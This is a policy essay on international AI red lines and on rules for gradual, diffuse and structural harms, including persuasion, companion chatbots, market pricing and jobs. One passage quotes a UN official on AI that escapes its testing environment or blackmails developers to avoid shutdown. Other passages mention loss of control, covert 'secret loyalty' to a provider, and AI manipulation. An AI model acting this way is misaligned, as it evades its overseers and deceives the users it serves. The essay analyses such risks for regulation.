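The Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but its organizers suggested more modest steps by that deadline. The UN General Assembly could invite negotiations on red lines, or a group of willing countries could announce the start of treaty talks. The organizers want the treaty to include a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. That body might recommend additions to the list, but the organizers do not propose a schedule for reviewing it.

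On September 7, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Türk described AI as "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. These are flagrant failures, but he also complained that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI. His speech shows that someone can call for red lines and still raise a structural problem. But an appeal has no procedure for adding rules later, so governments would have to include one in any agreement.

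The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and that it relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the companies had agreed to establish standards and best practices, and he wants to use that work to discuss limits on AI development. The accord could therefore expand, but probably only as far as the companies wish.

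The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more specific. It came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, largely the same subjects as the main lists of red lines. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and this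 commitment could eventually extend beyond those subjects.

The Paris Call allows for growth in some respects. In the text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories say they aim to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". Other governments and companies can still join, and the signatories will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. They also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public database, which could help show where limits are needed, as the Montreal Protocol's expert panels do.

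However, new members do not make the commitments stricter. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French Center for AI Safety, one of the organizers of the Global Call, criticized it for lacking enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Without a date for reconsidering the commitments, signatories can collect worrying results for years without having to act on them. Another opportunity may come in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 and plans to feature AI prominently on the agenda.

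Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the limits that the Paris Call lacks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity over N tokens is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)

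A lower value means better predictions. Perplexity is e^L, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's own computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematical problems, and the company expects more major abilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as in the formula, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the later model. So small changes in the measure can accompany large changes in what models can do.

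Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. These would be capability thresholds, not behavioral red lines. He did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect, and The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the idea.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*, Pachocki wants a standard that defines a first limit and the milestones developers must reach before exceeding it. Such limits would loosen as safety research progressed, whereas the Montreal Protocol's became stricter as scientists learned more about the danger. Developers would need better safeguards for each increase in capability, but nothing in this arrangement would extend the limits to new kinds of harm.

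The measure itself would also need review. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but permitted GPT-5.2.

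In a September essay, Pachocki called for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory, with auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them, as Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. Fauchet also wants limits enforced, because voluntary ones "reward whoever ignores them". He wants the leading companies to agree on limits first and then take the agreement to governments in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and elsewhere.

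Fauchet's main worry is jobs, which none of the main lists of red lines protects. He hopes that limits on capability would slow automation enough for workers to retrain. This is an advantage over behavioral red lines, because a model can replace people without misbehaving, but a less capable model can replace fewer of them. Companies could still replace workers with models within the limit, though. The limit would also rise once researchers learned to monitor AI better, even if displaced workers hadn't found new jobs.

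## What rules could cover the harms that red lines leave out?

Limits on capability like those Pachocki wants would slow every use of AI, including harmless ones. A more targeted rule would have to specify a particular gradual or diffuse harm and how much of it is too much. Persuasion is a useful test case because AI companies, campaigners and researchers have all tried to set limits on it. Hundreds of millions of persuasive messages could decide an election, even though a single one is rarely dangerous.

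### Attempts to draw a line around persuasion

OpenAI once had such a line. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy it uses to judge whether models are safe to develop and release. The first version graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, autonomy and persuasion. A model would have reached the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI also planned to search for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers outside the four areas.

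In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level for persuasion, two steps below critical.

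OpenAI explained that it already prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views. A red line on use therefore replaced a limit on the model. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quoted this explanation but still objected. thezvi had counted persuasion among the first framework's strengths because other companies' frameworks left it out. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the policy research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

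By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points to a difficulty with any such threshold. It reports tests on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, and finds that more frequent attempts to manipulate people do not always have greater effects on them. A company that counted manipulative tactics could therefore reach a different verdict from one that measured whether people changed their minds. A model might also pass in one country or on one subject and fail in another.

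The Global Call for AI Red Lines offers a third version, on "superhuman persuasion". It would prohibit companies from deploying a system if its persuasive abilities demonstrably exceed those of human experts and someone uses it to manipulate large populations at once. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed a broader line. It would keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs, or make people emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users.

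### Experts against chatbots

Researchers now have good data on whether AI is more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the study.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of human persuader moved people than the control chat did, and how many more points AI moved them.

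| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours, and earned more if they did well. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them about eight more hours with a coaching tool, which let them see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed AI by 4.1 points.

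The AI outperformed the coached debaters when it sent messages of about 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made it write like a human, with messages of about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, it did no better than the debaters. This is probably because it made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 without them.

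In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

### Where a persuasion line would break

These results suggest that a line at "human expert level" would come too late, at least for text. The experiments included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so a ban based on ability alone could have removed products that hundreds of millions of people already used. The Global Call's version avoids this because it applies only if someone also uses the system for mass manipulation. But a developer cannot show before release how its customers will behave, so enforcement would depend mostly on the rule about use.

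"Expert level" also depends on which experts and which test are used. The canvassers were slightly less persuasive than the amateurs who did best in the tournament. A developer could pass by limiting the length and speed of its model's messages during the test, then sell the model without those limits. Regulators could require political chatbots to keep the limits, but someone who wanted a detailed explanation of a tax proposal would then get a worse one.

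A persuasion score does not distinguish manipulation from good teaching either, so a propagandist and an honest campaigner might get the same score. Few people would object to a chatbot that increased donations to a children's charity by giving accurate facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making false claims.

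Another problem is that the effects of persuasion fade. The researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A ten-point limit would have classed AI as dangerous on the day of the conversation but harmless at the follow-up.

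Even the smaller effect could matter if people talk to chatbots every day. Five conversations would move someone 9.5 points if each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and the effects added up. They might not add up, because later conversations might only repeat earlier ones, or a rival campaign's chatbot might cancel the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations, and people can agree more with a policy without changing their vote.

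Red lines on *how* a system persuades look more practical. A regulator could check a sample of a political chatbot's factual claims and cap the share that may be false. Participants at the Athens Roundtable singled out secret loyalty, where a system covertly serves its provider's interests instead of the user's. Testers could look for this by asking a chatbot to compare its maker's products with a competitor's and swapping the brand names in half of the tests.

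Neither rule would stop a rich campaign from using honest, one-sided chatbots to outargue a poorer rival. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could also gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That power would be structural, and a system could contribute to it without lying.

### Warnings before the red line

A regulator can avoid some of these problems if crossing a line triggers an investigation instead of a ban. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, call this kind of threshold a yellow line. Models below it would need only basic tests, while those above it would need stricter checks because they may be approaching a red line. The paper argues for the idea but does not test it.

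Yellow lines suit gradual harm because a mistaken investigation costs much less than a mistaken ban. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a chatbot does $100 million of harm a year, and its users would lose $50 million a year without it. The expected harm is $5 million a year, far less than users would lose if the product were withdrawn. But a $1 million investigation that would reliably find and fix the problem is worth the money. A yellow line can therefore apply to behavior that is worrying enough to study, even if it is not obviously unacceptable.

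*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the idea to persuasion. Under its recommended yellow line, a model enters the warning zone if it persuades its targets more than 60% of the time. The paper concludes that current models are in this zone and calls for safety reviews and restrictions on some uses.

A warning that applies to current models in general does little to help a regulator decide which one to investigate first. The researchers also based the 60% figure on their own tests, without evidence that harm becomes more likely at that point. Each test lasted only one session, so they could not assess the red line itself, which they describe as severe or autonomous mass manipulation, and nobody can say how close the yellow line is to it.

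The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers ten newer models and includes experiments on persuading people and other models. It also proposes training models to hold a consistent position under pressure. This could protect an AI agent from a manipulative one, but it may leave the trained model just as able to persuade people as before.

### Lines on patterns of reasoning

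Lee would widen red lines by applying them to the priorities behind a model's outputs instead of to single outputs. This could help with gradual harm because a slight bias in every answer might show up as a pattern even if no answer crosses a line. If a model consistently put security ahead of personal freedom, for example, a regulator would not need to list every medical, legal or educational question where this might matter.

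The PRISM framework measures priorities through forced choices. It uses ten basic values, such as security, power and care for others, and presents them two at a time, which makes 45 pairs. Each pair appears in scenarios from seven professional fields, with 15 levels of severity and four time frames:

45 × 7 × 15 × 4 = 18,900 scenarios

A value's win rate is the share of its scenarios in which the model chose it. Lee also measured win rates for ten types of evidence and ten types of source. In all, Lee gave seven models about 397,000 choices. Lee uses the win rates to define 27 warning signals. A model triggers one if security wins at least 95% of the time, and another if power enters its top five values.

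GPT-5 nano, a small model, was unusually consistent in its preferences. It chose security in 96.6% of the relevant scenarios, and it preferred systematic reviews as evidence and governments as sources almost as often. Six of the seven models put security first in defense scenarios, only two more than the four that put it first overall.

The evidence supports using PRISM to find differences between models, but not yet to find danger. Lee acknowledges that nobody has validated the link between a model's forced choices and what it writes freely. A chatbot that picks security over freedom in a two-way choice might still give balanced advice to a patient. Independent tests are especially important because Lee is the only author and runs the organization that developed the framework.

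Lee set the thresholds by looking at the same seven models, which is a deeper problem for catching gradual harm. Ranking power in the top five counts as a warning sign because all seven models ranked it ninth or tenth. This method can identify an unusual model, but it treats any fault the models all share as normal. Flattery may be such a fault, since all the leading chatbots learn partly from what people like. PRISM also would not measure flattery directly, because none of its ten values is a wish to please the user.

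PRISM is therefore closer to a yellow line than a red one. Lee says the results, which are cheap to collect, should help decide which models need more expensive testing. Two of the seven models triggered the same signal for letting one value dominate. The value was security in one model and universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, in the other. A person would still have to judge whether either was a problem.

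### The European combination of a list and a duty

The European Union combines a short list with a duty to consider harms outside it. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. Verdict's *EU introduces code of practice for general-purpose AI* explains that the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and that the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of advanced models.

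The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and from the concentration of power.

The Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign at all. OpenAI thus agreed to assess manipulation only months after it removed persuasion from its own framework. Companies can remove risks from their own frameworks whenever they like, but not from the EU's list.

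On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the Commission can also cut off a company's access to the European market, and that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

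The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies on safety and security. The accounts differ on what those companies had to explain, and Mondaq's is more detailed. A request for information does not establish that a company broke the law.

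The AI Office has also begun to settle what the Code means in practice. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office met with signatories in July 2026 and told them that evidence of how people actually use a model can inform the assessment of systemic risk. The office also said that companies may rely on marginal-risk clauses, which let a developer argue that its model adds little to an existing danger, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. These limits matter for diffuse harm because, without them, ten companies that each add a tenth of a problem could all make this argument.

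However, the Code lets developers propose their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable. A company could identify emotional dependence as a systemic risk, define an acceptable level and report that its chatbot is below that level. The AI Office can challenge that judgment, but it would need its own data. The AI Office also won't enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

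Regulators can act faster when a rule clearly defines what it prohibits, as a narrower European rule shows. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the same day, the Commission used another law to ask Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of "nudification" apps on their services. Everyone involved knew what to look for, whereas investigators of systemic risks to mental health would first have to agree on what to measure.

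### Looking for harm after release

Regulators need evidence from after release to address harms that build up over months. Participants at the Athens Roundtable argued for mandatory monitoring of AI systems with many users because harms to mental health and children's development accumulate through repeated interaction. According to The Future Society, they suggested that the law require developers to track real-world performance, report incidents automatically and submit to periodic checks by outsiders.

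Monitoring works best with a comparison group. Before a company gives everyone an update, it could give the new version to a million randomly chosen users and keep another million on the old one. By the rule of thumb from the insomnia example, a comparison this large could detect a rise in severe insomnia from 1.0% to 1.04%. No trial before release would be nearly that precise.

The company would still have to decide which harms to look for. It could survey users about their health, but those who answer may not be representative. Monitoring also gives a company a reason to collect intimate data about its users. A regulator could limit the harm to privacy by letting independent researchers analyze the data and publish only totals.

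Incident reports need no comparison group and can reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure. The Future Society describes them as early warnings that can also show where new red lines belong. Drug regulators use side-effect reports similarly. One report of an unusual rash proves little, but 50 similar reports about a new drug justify a study.

Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing an incident. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to someone's health and major disruptions of infrastructure. A user who has slowly become more dependent on a chatbot may have nothing to report. Regulators could widen the definition, but then they might receive millions of trivial complaints. For small harms, they might do better to accept short complaints from anyone and investigate only when many describe the same problem.

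### Lawsuits and companion chatbots

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so lawmakers do not have to foresee every way a system could fail. But Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, argues that it is often nearly impossible to explain why a modern AI system produced a particular output. Herbosch prefers narrow duties within existing areas of law, such as good documentation, and rejects both sweeping rules and a ban on regulation. Records of what a company tested and knew could help a victim show that the company had ignored a danger.

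Documentation would not help the insomnia victims enough, because nobody can tell which one of every 11 cases the chatbot caused. If each of the 11 people lost $11,000, a court would usually award them nothing. Under *proportional liability*, the company would pay each of them one-eleventh of that loss, or $1,000. Its total payment of $11,000 would equal the damage it had done. Most courts don't allow this. The calculation also needs a reliable estimate of the increase in cases, which would have to come from monitoring.

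California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is more specific. It covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like a friendship or romance. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must disclose that it is AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

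Part of this law works like a red line because it targets acts that are plainly wrong even once. The three-hour reminder instead addresses accumulated use, but there is little reason to expect it to have a large effect. In the experiment on warning labels for flattering AI, the labels barely changed how far the AI's advice swayed people, and a lonely teenager can dismiss a reminder in a second.

SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which makes it worthwhile to sue over a small loss. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will help researchers follow acute distress, but they won't show whether users are seeing less of their friends.

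### Rules for markets and workplaces

Addressing structural harm calls for authorities that can examine a whole market. Britain's competition authority can investigate a market and order changes without showing that any company broke the law. In 2009, its predecessor required the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports because common ownership was weakening competition. An authority with this power could respond to the pricing programs that kept prices high without an agreement. It might limit how often sellers can change prices, so a company that undercuts its rivals keeps the extra customers for longer.

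This would be a blunt remedy, because fast price changes can also benefit customers, as when a shop marks down food that is about to spoil. The authority would need evidence that high prices came from the programs' responses to one another and not from rising costs. It could compare markets where margins rose after several sellers adopted similar software with markets where only one seller did.

U.S. labor law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and in 2025 New York began asking on its notices whether automation was a cause. But a company that stops hiring beginners without laying anyone off doesn't have to file a notice. Since the payroll data show a gap mainly among young workers, a government that wanted an early warning would do better to collect data on hiring by age and occupation.

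Detecting job losses does not prevent them. Governments can pay for retraining, or tax wages less and profits more so that companies save less by replacing people. They can also give workers a say in how employers use AI. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which represents the staff, before it introduces technology to monitor their behavior or performance. That rule would apply to a warehouse even if its tracking software had passed an audit.

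Rules on delegation could address the loss of human control more directly. Some participants at the Athens Roundtable wanted people to have a right to challenge any AI-driven decision that materially affects their lives. They also wanted no AI system to decide criminal punishments. Discussing military AI, they warned that it is hard to verify whether a human overseer merely approves whatever the system recommends. An auditor could test this in an office that handles benefit claims by planting 100 wrong recommendations among the real ones. If officials caught only ten, their approval would be close to a formality.

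### Can companies comply on paper?

A developer with an open-ended duty to look for "risks to society as a whole" cannot know when it has looked hard enough. Verdict reported that the heads of companies including Airbus and BNP Paribas urged Brussels to pause its AI rules, which they considered unclear and bad for competitiveness. A company might also have consultants list 100 risks and rate each one "low", then leave its product unchanged. Soares says the European rules could remain largely obligations on paper.

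Regulators can reduce the vagueness over time by deciding cases, as the AI Office has begun to do with the Code. They can also limit the cost. The EU's duty to look for systemic risks applies only to developers of the most advanced models, and companies that sign the Code can expect less paperwork than those that prove compliance in other ways. Herbosch's narrower duties would cost even less, but they rely on existing law to define what is wrong. That works for discrimination, but few laws define how much influence over a user's beliefs is too much.

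Paper compliance is the most serious of the three complaints. One remedy is to make developers commit to predictions that outsiders can check. Suppose a company states that its chatbot confirms a user's delusion in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. If auditors find no examples in a random sample of n conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Finding none in 30,000 conversations would therefore support the company's claim.

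Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, the same sample would contain about 23 such conversations, and the company would have to account for them. Auditors would need access to private conversations and a reliable way to rate them. As a partial alternative, the AI Office could use its power to test models itself, running thousands of simulated conversations without reading anyone's messages.

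This remedy does not work for every risk. No developer can make a testable prediction about how its model will affect democracy ten years from now. For risks like this, a developer with a duty to look may produce only a thoughtful memo. The early period of enforcement will influence how seriously companies take that duty. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the EU to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

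### Which instrument fits which harm?

No single instrument covers all these harms, and the body that can detect a problem often has no power to correct it. The table matches each kind of harm with evidence that could reveal it and an authority that could respond.

| Harm | What could detect it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Flagrant failure, such as a break-in | Tests before release, activity logs and incident reports | AI regulators, prosecutors and courts |
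| Gradual harm to users, such as dependence | Random comparisons of users over months | AI regulators and consumer protection agencies |
| Diffuse financial loss | Audits of many transactions together | Consumer protection agencies, and courts in group lawsuits |
| Slight bias in decisions about people | Paired tests and data on outcomes | Equality bodies and courts |
| Mass manipulation | Fact-checks of sampled claims, tests for secret loyalty and trials with repeated conversations | AI regulators and election authorities |
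| High prices without an agreement | Data on prices and margins across a market | Competition authorities |
| Loss of jobs or of entry-level training | Data on hiring, wages and labor's share of income | Labor ministries and legislatures |
| Gradual disempowerment | Tests of human oversight and trends in how far institutions rely on people | Legislatures, with no specialized body |

Companies hold much of the evidence in the first five rows, so the instruments in those rows depend on a legal right to obtain it. Insiders can help when a company is reluctant to share it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has launched tools for whistleblowers and for complaints, and that a panel of 60 independent experts will support its enforcement.

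Governments already collect most of the data on jobs and could start collecting more on disempowerment. A legislature could ask its public auditor to report each year how many official decisions AI systems made or drafted, and how often people overruled them. The auditor could not order a ministry to rely less on AI, but legislators would have the figures while they still had the power to change course.
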